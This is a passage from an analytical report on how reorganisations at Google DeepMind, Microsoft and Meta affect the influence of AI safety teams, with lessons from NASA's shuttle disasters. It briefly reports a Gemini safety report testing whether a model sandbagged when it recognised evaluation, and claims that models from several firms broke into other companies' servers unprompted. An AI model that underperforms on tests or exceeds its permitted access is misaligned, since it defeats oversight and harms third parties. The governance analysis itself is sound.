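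This was a fairly sensible division of labour between research and product review. The drawback was that the researchers now worked for a laboratory under heavy pressure to release better models. They had not been independent reviewers before, since their old division also did research, but that division had less at stake in each Gemini launch.

DeepMind had its own vice president for responsibility, Helen King. In February 2026, she and Laurie Richardson, vice president for trust and safety, jointly presented Google's responsible AI efforts in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Google's full *Progress Report* (2026) names DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves new models. Applications built on those models go through separate reviews.

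Google also has an Artificial General Intelligence Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company. The council discusses technical safety and other long-term subjects, and makes recommendations to the board and management. Safety questions can reach the directors this way, but Google doesn't describe the council as a place to appeal a particular launch.

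Until the summer of 2026, DeepMind's responsibility staff worked in the same organisation as the forum that approved Gemini models. That probably helped them learn about a model early and know whom to call about it. It also meant that they were assessing the organisation that employed them.

### DeepMind's responsibility team goes to global affairs

DeepMind's leadership changed first. On 5 August 2026, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's cofounder, told staff that Hassabis would stop running DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over, reporting to Pichai and overseeing Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app. Fortune (2026) reported that staff in London were shocked and wondered whether Hassabis would keep any real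 influence over the laboratory's direction.

Neither memo mentioned the responsibility team. About three weeks later, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email announcing that the team would move to global affairs (Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team*). The move was due in early September and was part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google.

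The team's work was much more technical than that of the ethics reviewers who had joined compliance in 2022. It tested models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. Some members told managers that the move would make their research less independent and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini developers were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, another summary of the Journal's story, adds that they worried that they might not be able to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES reports that they also feared missing cybersecurity threats in new models.

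Several of them asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The Journal reported that King and the company promised the team would keep its access, computing power and staffing. Google said publicly that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products.

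#### Independent of whom?

The staff said that distance from the people who build a product would make them less independent, although the three lines model treats that distance as a source of independence.

They had a point, because the team's new boss may have different interests from the old one. Suppose the team finds that long conversations with a chatbot make some lonely users more isolated. A research executive may see a flaw in the model and a delay to the schedule. A policy executive may see evidence for a future lawsuit, or a difficult question at a parliamentary hearing, and may prefer that the team study something else. Both have reasons to dislike the result, but the policy executive has a stronger reason to stop anyone from writing it down. There is no evidence that this has happened at Google, but it is a risk of putting researchers in a division whose work includes defending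 the company.

However, in 2024 global affairs also contained the compliance office and trust and safety, which can both act as a second line, so calling it a lobbying department is a bit misleading. If the 90 people now work beside the trust and safety staff who test Google's products, under a manager whose job is to challenge DeepMind, they may have become more independent of the model builders without coming under the lobbyists' control. If they report to someone who also handles government relations, the staff's fears look much more reasonable. The published accounts give the name of the division but not of the new manager.

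#### Access that nobody can promise

Google can guarantee the team an account on the right servers, a copy of each model before release and a fixed amount of computing time. It can't as easily guarantee that a Gemini engineer will mention over lunch that next month's training run uses a new source of biology data. A tester who hears this can prepare a suitable test before the run ends. Otherwise, they may not learn about the data until the model is finished.

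For the first Gemini models, a group outside the model development team already tested for dangerous capabilities at the end of important stages. It kept its test questions out of the training data and gave the developers only general findings, so that the developers couldn't train the model to pass. That was a good reason for some distance, but the testers still needed the developers to share information freely with them.

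Google may have refused the transfers to keep a skilled team together, since the people who could most easily find work elsewhere in DeepMind were probably the ones it most needed to keep. But the refusals also mean that a specialist who thinks the team's new position makes the job pointless has to put up with it or resign. As for the promises of computing power and staff, OpenAI had also publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team.

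### Who accepts the risk of a new Gemini?

Google's process for assessing dangerous capabilities closely resembles enterprise risk management (ERM) as banks practise it. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies a risk and assesses how bad it would be without safeguards (the inherent risk). It then adds safeguards, assesses the risk that remains (the residual risk), and decides whether to accept it.

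The last step matters most to a safety specialist who objects to a launch. Once a model has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds, Google may release it outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has judged the residual risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify this function or the executive in charge of it. Its three-sentence section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures".

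The function may well be DeepMind's Launch Review forum, since Google says the forum approves model releases. In that case, the move to global affairs separated the testers from the people who decide what to do with their results. This could help, because the testers would no longer work for the head of the laboratory that wants the launch, but it could also exclude them from the launch decision. The effect depends largely on whether the head of the responsibility team has a seat on the forum, and whether the forum can approve a model without that person's signature. Google doesn't clarify either point in the framework or the progress report.

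The framework also gives decision-makers a lot of discretion. When they judge a model's risk of misuse, they may consider what other companies' public models can do. Google reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if those models are equally capable and have few safeguards. So a tester could show that a new Gemini model gives real help with a dangerous pathogen, and the forum could reply that a rival's model already gives the same help. Both might be right, but the tester would then lose the argument over a question about competitors, which the tester can't answer with biological tests.

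### What has happened since the move?

Google still covers the team's subjects. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has long chapters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and on harmful manipulation, and both include tests by independent outsiders. The first chapter also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately did badly. OpenAI's critics worried that a company with separate specialists for each risk might miss this problem, so it is encouraging that Google examined it as part of the biological assessment.

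This is only weak evidence that the team kept its influence. The report came out about a month after the planned move, so the staff may have designed many of the tests while they still worked in DeepMind, and they probably still knew the Gemini developers personally. If the move reduces their access, the effect will probably appear gradually, as those developers change jobs and new ones arrive who don't know the testers. A company can also publish a thorough assessment even if its testers can no longer delay anything.

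Google has promised the White House that it will have an internal team monitoring model safety by 31 December, so it will soon have to decide who does that work. The 90 people in global affairs would be an obvious choice, because they already test models and no longer report to DeepMind. If Google gives them the job and a direct route to the board, they could end up with more authority than they had before the move, which many of them opposed. If it creates a separate team, they may end up supplying test results for that team to review.

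### Microsoft cuts one team and keeps another

Microsoft had both a central policy office and a team that worked directly with product designers. It kept the office and cut the team.

The design team, Ethics and Society, had about 30 members at its peak in 2020 and belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had cut it to about seven people in a reorganisation in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told staff at the time that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said the team was evolving rather than disappearing, with more of its work moving into individual product teams. Five months later, Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team during 10,000 layoffs across the company.

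Microsoft defended itself by saying it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI, both in product teams and in the central Office of Responsible AI. That seems to be true. In its 2024 transparency report, the company counted more than 400 people working on the subject, more than half of them full time, up from 350 a year earlier.

Former members replied that the central office wrote principles, while Ethics and Society showed designers what those principles meant for a particular product. When Microsoft was preparing an image generator for its Bing search engine, the team warned that the tool could hurt artists by imitating their styles, and suggested blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool with the public without adopting this suggestion. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns.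 This dispute began before the final cut, so even a team that worked closely with designers could not be sure that Microsoft would follow its advice.

#### The sensitive-uses review

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, is part of the company's legal and corporate affairs group. Its strongest tool is the sensitive-uses review. Employees must report a planned AI system if it could affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The office then examines the case and can require changes or limits before work continues. It can take difficult cases to senior executives.

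Microsoft requires teams to report sensitive projects, whereas Google's old ethics review was optional for most teams. Microsoft counted more than 900 submissions between 2019 and the end of 2023, about 300 of them in 2023. These totals don't show how often the office changed anything. But in one early case Microsoft has cited, it refused to supply a California police force with live face recognition for officers' cars and body cameras.

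The review still relies on employees to recognise that a project is sensitive and report it, because a central office can't examine a system it doesn't know about.

#### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve OpenAI's most powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early, unreleased form of GPT-4.

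This became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. He said the board learned of the test after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. A Microsoft spokesperson first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company admitted that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model. It said the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand but gave its approval later.

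The board had authority over this kind of decision, and its members came from the two companies with the most reason to respect it. It failed because somebody went ahead without its approval. Perhaps the Bing team thought a small trial was not a real release, an easy mistake for engineers who test new features on a fraction of their users every week. A technical lock would have worked better than a rule. If the model could not run on Bing's servers until the board had entered its approval, the question of what counted as a release would have come up before the trial.

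Microsoft's arrangement has stayed broadly the same since then. The central office sets the rules, and specialists in engineering and product groups apply them. Microsoft's 2025 framework for the most capable models leaves decisions on high-risk models to the executives responsible for AI governance, or to people they appoint. Unlike Google's framework, it puts a specified class of senior people in charge. But a policy office that reports through the legal department still has to persuade those executives, who also have to consider the business.

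### Meta moves its team into product and automates reviews

Meta created its responsible AI team in 2019. Business Insider reported that layoffs in 2023 had left little of the team, and that its proposals had to go through long negotiations with other departments before anyone could act on them. In November of that year, The Information reported that Meta had broken the team up, moving most members to the group that builds generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure.

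Meta's explanation was similar to Google's in April 2024 and OpenAI's in 2026. The company said it wanted these people closer to the development of its core products and technologies, and that they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. They probably did see new models earlier. They also now reported to managers whose main task was to catch up with OpenAI, and Meta didn't explain who would escalate an objection those managers rejected.

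Most of Meta's checks on ordinary product changes happened elsewhere. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to review new products for privacy risks. It built a large risk review operation whose human reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users.

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from software, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Human review is no longer the default. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it would audit the software's decisions. But internal documents NPR had seen showed that Meta was also considering automation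 in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Automated review can apply the same rule every time, while a person who has to approve hundreds of trivial changes will start to skim them. It can also give an answer on the first day of a project, when the design is easy to change. But the decision depends on how the product team answers the questionnaire, and the team may not know which facts would worry a specialist. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't judge them mainly on privacy.

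In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to the New York Times. Michel Protti, the chief compliance and privacy officer, told staff that the company had replaced many manual reviews with a more consistent automated process and needed fewer people in some roles. This is a reasonable saving if the software handles the easy cases well, but the specialists Meta cut were also the people who would have noticed when a seemingly easy case was hard.

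By the start of 2026, Meta had no separate responsible AI team, software made most of its routine risk decisions, and the company had fewer people to check them. That July, according to Blueprint for Free Speech, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies whose models broke into other firms' servers without a human telling them to. There is no sign that Meta's job cuts or automated reviews caused this. A product questionnaire is not designed to catch a model that misbehaves during testing, and a larger staff of privacy reviewers might not have caught it either.

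### Did any of these teams join a true enterprise risk function?

None of these moves put safety staff under a chief risk officer. Google's 2022 move came closest, because a compliance office is a normal part of the second line. But the ethics reviewers didn't gain what makes a bank's risk function powerful, such as compulsory review or a known right to take a dispute to the board.

Meta had a risk organisation under a chief compliance and privacy officer, but it sent its responsible AI staff to product and infrastructure instead. Two years later it shrank the risk organisation. That department had developed around a privacy settlement, so its staff knew far more about personal data than about biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

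Alphabet has strengthened its general risk oversight for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. In 2025 it agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of a $500 million settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust troubles. DeepMind's responsibility team could benefit if its findings reach that committee, but its place in global affairs does not guarantee that they will.

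### How the moves score on the tests of influence

The table applies the seven tests of influence to each move. "Better" and "worse" compare the likely position of the people who did the safety or ethics work after the move with the position before it. A question mark means evidence is missing.

Many of the entries for access and timing are expectations based on where the staff went, because outsiders rarely learn what they could see or when. The two columns on the right are almost empty. Former employees have described pressure and lost influence, but their accounts don't show whether a particular reorganisation made objecting riskier. The table's only decisions are Google's change to Bard and Microsoft's dispute over its image generator, and neither has a matching record from before or after the move for comparison.

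| Move | Access to information | Timing | Reporting line | Stop authority | Resources | Protection from reprisal | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: ethics reviewers to compliance, 2022 | ? | ? | Mixed: no launch of its own, but a duty to protect the company | Same: review still optional for most teams | ? | ? | ? (Bard altered in 2023) |
| Google: most reviewers to trust and safety, 2024 | ? | Better, according to Google | Same division | ? | Worse: two senior people left | ? | ? |
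| Google: Research staff to DeepMind, 2024 | Better | Better | Worse | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Google: DeepMind's responsibility team to global affairs, 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | Mixed: outside DeepMind, but in the division that lobbies | ? | Same, if Google keeps its promise | ? | ? |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society reduced and cut, 2022–2023 | ? | ? | Worse: work moved to product teams | ? | Worse for design work, better for the company as a whole | ? | ? (image generator disputed) |
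| Meta: responsible AI team to product and infrastructure, 2023 | Better | Better | Worse | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Meta: reviews automated and risk staff cut, 2025 | Worse: software relies on the product team's answers | Mixed: faster answers, fewer human reviews | ? | Worse: human approval no longer the default | Worse | ? | ? |

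## How does a safety team lose influence while it keeps its name and budget?

Nobody appears to have lost a job when Google moved its ethics reviewers and, later, DeepMind's responsibility team, but some of the people involved expected to have less influence afterwards. Sociologists have studied this kind of loss of influence since the 1940s in government agencies, large companies and the US space programme. Most of the mechanisms they describe don't require anyone to be dishonest or to dislike the safety team.

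### An office that outsiders expect to see

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations have many departments and procedures that seem to do little to coordinate their work because society considers those structures proper. Once courts, professions and the public expect a serious company to have a safety department, a company without one looks negligent. Setting one up makes the company look legitimate whether or not the department achieves anything.

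But obeying the department would often slow the work down. Managers therefore keep the department but let daily work diverge from the formal structure, which is called decoupling. Decoupling lasts because nobody inspects the work closely, and people rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". An AI developer could sincerely announce that safety staff review every model without ever comparing the list of models it released with the list they reviewed. If no manager can produce both lists, the policy is probably decoupled from the practice.

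This gap between policy and practice has become harder to maintain, because outsiders now ask for evidence that companies follow their own policies. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) describes a less obvious gap, in which a company follows its policy faithfully but the policy has little connection with the result people want. Bromley and Powell expected to find this where results are hard to measure and where staff champion a cause that comes from outside the company. AI safety meets both conditions. A team could run the same forty tests on every model, on time and with perfect records, and still miss the real dangers because the tests didn't cover them.

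A company in this position tends to publish figures about activity. Google's 500 ethics reviews in 2023 and Microsoft's 900 reports of sensitive projects are such figures, though the reviews may still have been useful. Bromley and Powell also expected repeated reform, since companies try again when a structure never quite produces the intended result. OpenAI's many reorganisations fit that prediction, but very fast growth could also explain them.

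Executives don't necessarily plan all this. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some did so deliberately, while in others the gap emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated.

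Vague laws encourage a related habit, symbolic compliance, which the sociologist Lauren Edelman described in a 1992 article on US civil rights law. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a summary of the article, the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work but didn't clearly define it, so employers had to work out what it meant and how to measure their compliance. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written procedures, which showed good intentions but left managers fairly free to hire as before. Compliance becomes symbolic when having the office counts as obeying the law. A company may show this by answering questions about results with a description of its organisation chart.

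Under the White House accord, an AI developer can similarly form the promised safety team without giving it the power to stop anything. Still, an office that a company creates for show can become a real one if the people it hires do the work their job titles describe.

### What people in these jobs describe

Two studies drew on interviews with people who had tried to do that. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, most of whom had ethics among their formal duties, and also used their own fieldwork in the industry. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and industry events. They had approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of non-disclosure agreements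 or their employers' legal advice.

Both samples probably overrepresent people with complaints, and few product managers were interviewed. Most interviewees worked on fairness and similar issues rather than biological weapons. The studies are therefore better evidence of how teams lose influence than of how often they lose it.

Ali and colleagues heard that product teams were usually agreeable and said they wanted to help. But as the launch date approached, one former employee recalled, colleagues said, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another said that no vice president would speak up for an ethics team that stood in the way of someone else's launch. Reviewers often saw a model only after the company had trained it, when a serious change would be expensive.

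Performance targets made this worse. Engineers had quarterly goals for revenue or monthly users, and the ethics staff had nothing comparable. When one interviewee recommended software that measures how well a model works for different groups of people, engineers asked whether they needed a score of 80 or 85 percent. The question was reasonable, but it often had no agreed answer, and teams usually give priority to goals with numeric targets.

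One director told the researchers that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six people are far too few to support a general claim, but repeating the exercise would be a good test for decoupling, and any AI developer could do it in an afternoon.

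A minority of interviewees worked at companies that required impact assessments and sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval, much as Microsoft does. They mostly liked the arrangement. At other companies, the outcome depended on one person's charm and courage. One interviewee, who had started his company's AI ethics work, left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection if he reported it.

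### Staying on good terms with the product team

Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor part of the American South. It needed local support, so it gave agricultural colleges and farm organisations a say in its decisions. This protected the agency from attack, but its partners steered the farm programme towards better-off farmers, and the agency ended up defending their interests.

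Co-optation means absorbing possible opponents to remove a threat. In the case Selznick studied, the people an agency absorbed gained real power. He also described a weaker form, in which they share public responsibility for decisions but have little say in them. A company that hires its critics may give them real power or only this shared responsibility. Safety staff who join a product team hope for real power, and working closely with the business can give them more say.

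The interviews show how they can end up with the second. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and presented herself as someone who would help them make a better product. Another had to be careful not to message engineers too often, because she depended on their goodwill. These tactics were sensible and probably got many problems fixed.

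But some objections can't be turned into advice about quality. Several interviewees described cases where the right answer was to leave AI out of a feature. Someone who has spent two years as the product team's helpful colleague will find that hard to say, and may stop noticing such cases. One could check for this by searching a team's past objections for any that would have delayed a product, made it less profitable or prevented it. If there are none in several years, either the company proposed nothing that warranted such an objection or the staff had learned not to raise them.

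### When harm to other people becomes a risk to the company

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, criticised enterprise risk management (ERM) itself in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), written after the financial crisis. He argued that boards and regulators had worked with an impoverished idea of risk appetite. He thought risk appetite should come from a continuing process that involves values as much as measurements. He also thought that ERM followed the "logic of the audit trail", failed to deal with how risks connect across boundaries, and at worst offered only an illusion of security.

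An audit trail can show that someone rated a risk, gave it an owner and closed it on time, but not that they wrote down the right risk. If the risk register covers only effects on the company, a risk officer may enter a model's help with a deadly pathogen as "regulatory and reputational exposure". The entry then looks like a matter for the legal department. Its lawyers reduce the exposure by updating the terms of use and preparing a public statement, and someone closes the entry even though the model is as dangerous as before.

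*Organizing risk* (2020), a review by Power and colleagues, calls changes in what a risk means "risk translation" and examines their political consequences. Risks are often translated into reputational risks. *Reputational risk as a logic of organizing in late modernity* (Power, Scheytt and colleagues, 2009) describes reputational risk as a pervasive influence on how organisations are structured and what they pay attention to. Power pointed out in *Risky business* that almost anything can damage a reputation, so managing reputation turns into managing everything. Managers then have to divide their attention between the pathogen and problems such as an executive's careless remark.

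Metcalf and colleagues found a mild example in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which warned investors in 2018 that AI products could raise ethical challenges that "adversely affect our revenues and operating results". Securities law requires such warnings, so this one reveals little about what Alphabet's staff cared about. But it shows how naturally a company describes an ethical problem as a financial one in its own documents.

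Some safety staff welcome translating their concerns into business terms because it gets managers to listen. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. But the argument for safety then depends on the money. An intern at a company that earned its revenue from user engagement told Ali and colleagues about a project to prove that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he worked there, so the default was to leave the activity alone. The proposed remedy usually shows when translation has gone too far, because it would reduce the company's liability without reducing the number of people who get hurt.

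### The silent safety programme at NASA

NASA lost two space shuttles, and each time investigators examined its safety organisation in unusual detail. *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, its members realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued in a teleconference with NASA the evening before the launch that it was too cold to fly, but nobody had thought to invite a safety representative.

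At NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the shuttle's boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy launch site, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. The chief engineer in Washington had overall responsibility for safety and a staff of 20, but only two of them worked on shuttle safety, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the number of flights grew, apparently because NASA now regarded the shuttle as routine.

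The warning signs were in NASA's own data. In the first nine flights, engineers found one problem with the O-rings in these joints. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was *Challenger*'s last, more than half of the missions had one. No one had assembled the figures properly, and Marshall's quality director said that if anyone had, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

### How a problem becomes normal

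The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that engineers and managers had together caused the disaster by following their own procedures. She rejected the popular story that reckless managers had overruled honest engineers.

She called one part of the process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for. They investigated and found reasons to think it acceptable, and the next flight returned safely. They came to expect that level of damage, so when somewhat worse damage appeared, they compared it with the new standard rather than the original design. Each step was small and had a technical justification. Metcalf and colleagues quote her conclusion that people reached a view that let them "carry on as if nothing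 was wrong".

An outsider can look for this process in the reasons people give for an exception. If the main one is that the last exception did no harm, the standard has probably started to loosen. AI developers run this risk whenever they raise a threshold just after a model has crossed it, although the original threshold may also have been a poor guess.

Vaughan's other term, structural secrecy, refers to what people can't know because of how an organisation divides its work. Specialists understand only their own part, and each level of management gives the next a shorter account. Jesse Moore, who ran NASA's human space flight, heard in 1985 that engineers would reduce O-ring damage by testing the joints at a higher pressure. Nobody told him that they were already using that pressure, or that the damage had become frequent just when they introduced it. The Rogers Commission concluded that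 nobody had deliberately deceived him but that he was "obviously misled".

Safety staff sometimes add to the secrecy themselves. In 1983 the safety director at NASA's Johnson centre proposed streamlining the system by dropping the duty to report many flight-safety problems to the shuttle's central managers, and the managers approved it. The best way to check for structural secrecy is to compare the specialists' original finding with the version that reached the decision-maker.

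### A new office without the money

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and be independent of the programmes. NASA created a headquarters office within months. Its head reported to the administrator but didn't get direct authority over safety throughout the agency, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on the programmes for funding.

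Government auditors warned in 1990 that NASA still lacked "an independent and effective safety organization". They noted that safety offices at its centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check, and recommended central funding. NASA never introduced it. Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so each programme's budget determined how much checking it received. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety function one of three "keys" to every launch, which would have let it stop any launch.

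In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck *Columbia*'s left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing another seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the accident to NASA's organisation as much as to the foam.

This time safety staff were in the meetings, as members of both the team that assessed the damage and the group that managed the mission, but the board found them "largely silent". NASA had fixed the problem of 1986, when nobody invited them, but they still had no means of doing their own detailed analysis. The board wrote that they could either rubber-stamp the shuttle programme's conclusions or try to win an argument in committee against people who nearly always knew more. One safety manager at the Johnson centre held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and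 had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

The other mechanisms were also at work. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. Engineers who worried about *Columbia* asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission management meeting. One of the briefing's slides mentioned only near the bottom that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the data behind their computer model. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but this policy was decoupled from practice.

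NASA's headquarters safety office was outside the shuttle programme and signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. Its separation didn't help much, because the office handled policy and advice while the programme controlled the engineers, the money and the waivers that allowed exceptions to the rules. The shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them were flying under waivers. NASA had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. The board also criticised the distance between safety specialists and mainstream engineering, which gave the specialists too little influence on the design.

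### Who owns the rules?

The board recommended an independent technical authority, staffed by engineers, that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards and would alone have the power to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own money and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

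The board's main model was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Navy makes the engineers who own the technical requirements responsible for safety, instead of leaving it to a separate office of inspectors. Programme managers can't relax a requirement to meet a deadline. The comparison has limits, since the Navy runs similar reactors year after year, while AI developers keep building models with abilities nobody has tested.

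In response, NASA formed an Engineering and Safety Center, which used specialists from across the country to run independent tests, analysis and reviews. This addressed the weakness that had silenced the safety staff in 2003, because someone outside the programme could now do the calculations. NASA also created technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, with a separate chain of command from the programme managers.

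The new arrangement faced a hard case in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned another part of the foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely.

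Safety concerns had more influence in 2006 than in 1986 or 2003, although one can read the 2006 decision as a failure because the shuttle flew despite objections from both people with the clearest duty to object. In 1986 nobody had asked the safety staff, and in 2003 they had said almost nothing. In 2006 the objections reached the head of the agency intact, and he took responsibility for rejecting them.

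The shuttle made 22 flights after *Columbia* without losing another crew before NASA retired it in 2011. This is weak evidence that it had become safer, because at its earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, it would still have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

### Does a safety team have to move for this to happen?

NASA's safety organisation failed in both of the ways that matter for AI developers. Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme kept quiet, and a separate headquarters office lacked the knowledge and authority to make a difference. The table shows where each mechanism is likely to be strongest. Its entries are inferred from NASA's history and the interviews, because neither the investigators nor the interviewers compared the same team in different places.

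| Mechanism | Inside research or product | In a risk, legal or policy function | In a standalone unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling and symbolic compliance | Possible, if managers relabel ordinary work as safety | Likely, if the function mainly produces records | Likely, because the unit is easy to show to outsiders and to leave out of decisions |
| Co-optation | Strongest, because colleagues and bosses want the launch | Moderate, with pressure to defend the company | Weaker, though the unit needs favours from engineers |
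| Harm to others becomes risk to the company | Weaker, though harm may become a matter of product quality | Strongest | Weaker, until the unit has to justify its budget |
| Structural secrecy | Staff know the model, but the board may not hear from them | Strong, because staff rely on other people's reports | Strong, for the same reason |
| Normalisation of deviance | Strongest, because staff live through every exception | Moderate, if past waivers justify new ones | Moderate, if the unit sees only the latest exception |

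Integration clearly makes some of these mechanisms worse, depending on where the team goes. A team moved into research is exposed mainly to co-optation and the normalisation of deviance, and one moved into a risk or legal function mainly to the shift in what counts as harm. A standalone unit avoids the worst of all three but is easy to decouple. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it was promised, which suggests that a team inside research can also be decoupled if it has its own name and a separate budget to fight for.

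Reorganisation itself also does damage, whichever way the team moves. Ali and colleagues found that frequent changes, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on and made it hard to learn what others had already tried. Those relationships may be most of the influence that people with little formal authority have.

*Columbia* is a more serious example. Boeing had been moving the analysis of debris strikes from California to Houston, and few of its experienced engineers wanted to relocate. In October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would make missions riskier until the end of 2003. *Columbia*'s last flight, three months later, was the first for which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California. They used a computer model far outside its tested range, and nobody called the people still at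 Boeing who might have warned them.

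## How can being closer to the business give safety staff more say?

NASA's headquarters safety office was outside the shuttle programme but still achieved little, partly because it was so far from the engineering. The case for integration starts from failures like that. A safety specialist who works with the engineers from the beginning can change a design while changes are still easy to make, and hears about problems that nobody would put in a report. Managers who create a risk have to deal with it themselves instead of leaving it to another department. Safety staff get a regular place in decision-making meetings. And if testing is part of the normal cost of building a model, the team doesn't need one friendly executive to protect its budget.

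OpenAI relied mainly on the argument about timing when it put its safety teams under a research executive. The other arguments are just as important, but the evidence for them is uneven, and much of the best evidence comes from outside AI. That evidence supports frequent contact between safety staff and the people they check, but it is much weaker on whether the two groups should share a boss.

### Two safety groups in the same laboratories

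*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of safety staff at a large American research university, health physicists, who oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers, who oversaw biological ones. Both groups had formal authority over the same scientists. The study uses two years of observations from 71 laboratories that both groups covered.

The health physicists did a lot of menial work with contaminated materials themselves, which took them into the laboratories all the time. The biosafety officers paid contractors to do this work and met the scientists mostly at annual inspections and training sessions. When a reorganisation gave the scientists a way to complain to managers, they complained repeatedly about the biosafety officers' advice and never about the health physicists'. The biosafety officers eventually lost control of their area of work.

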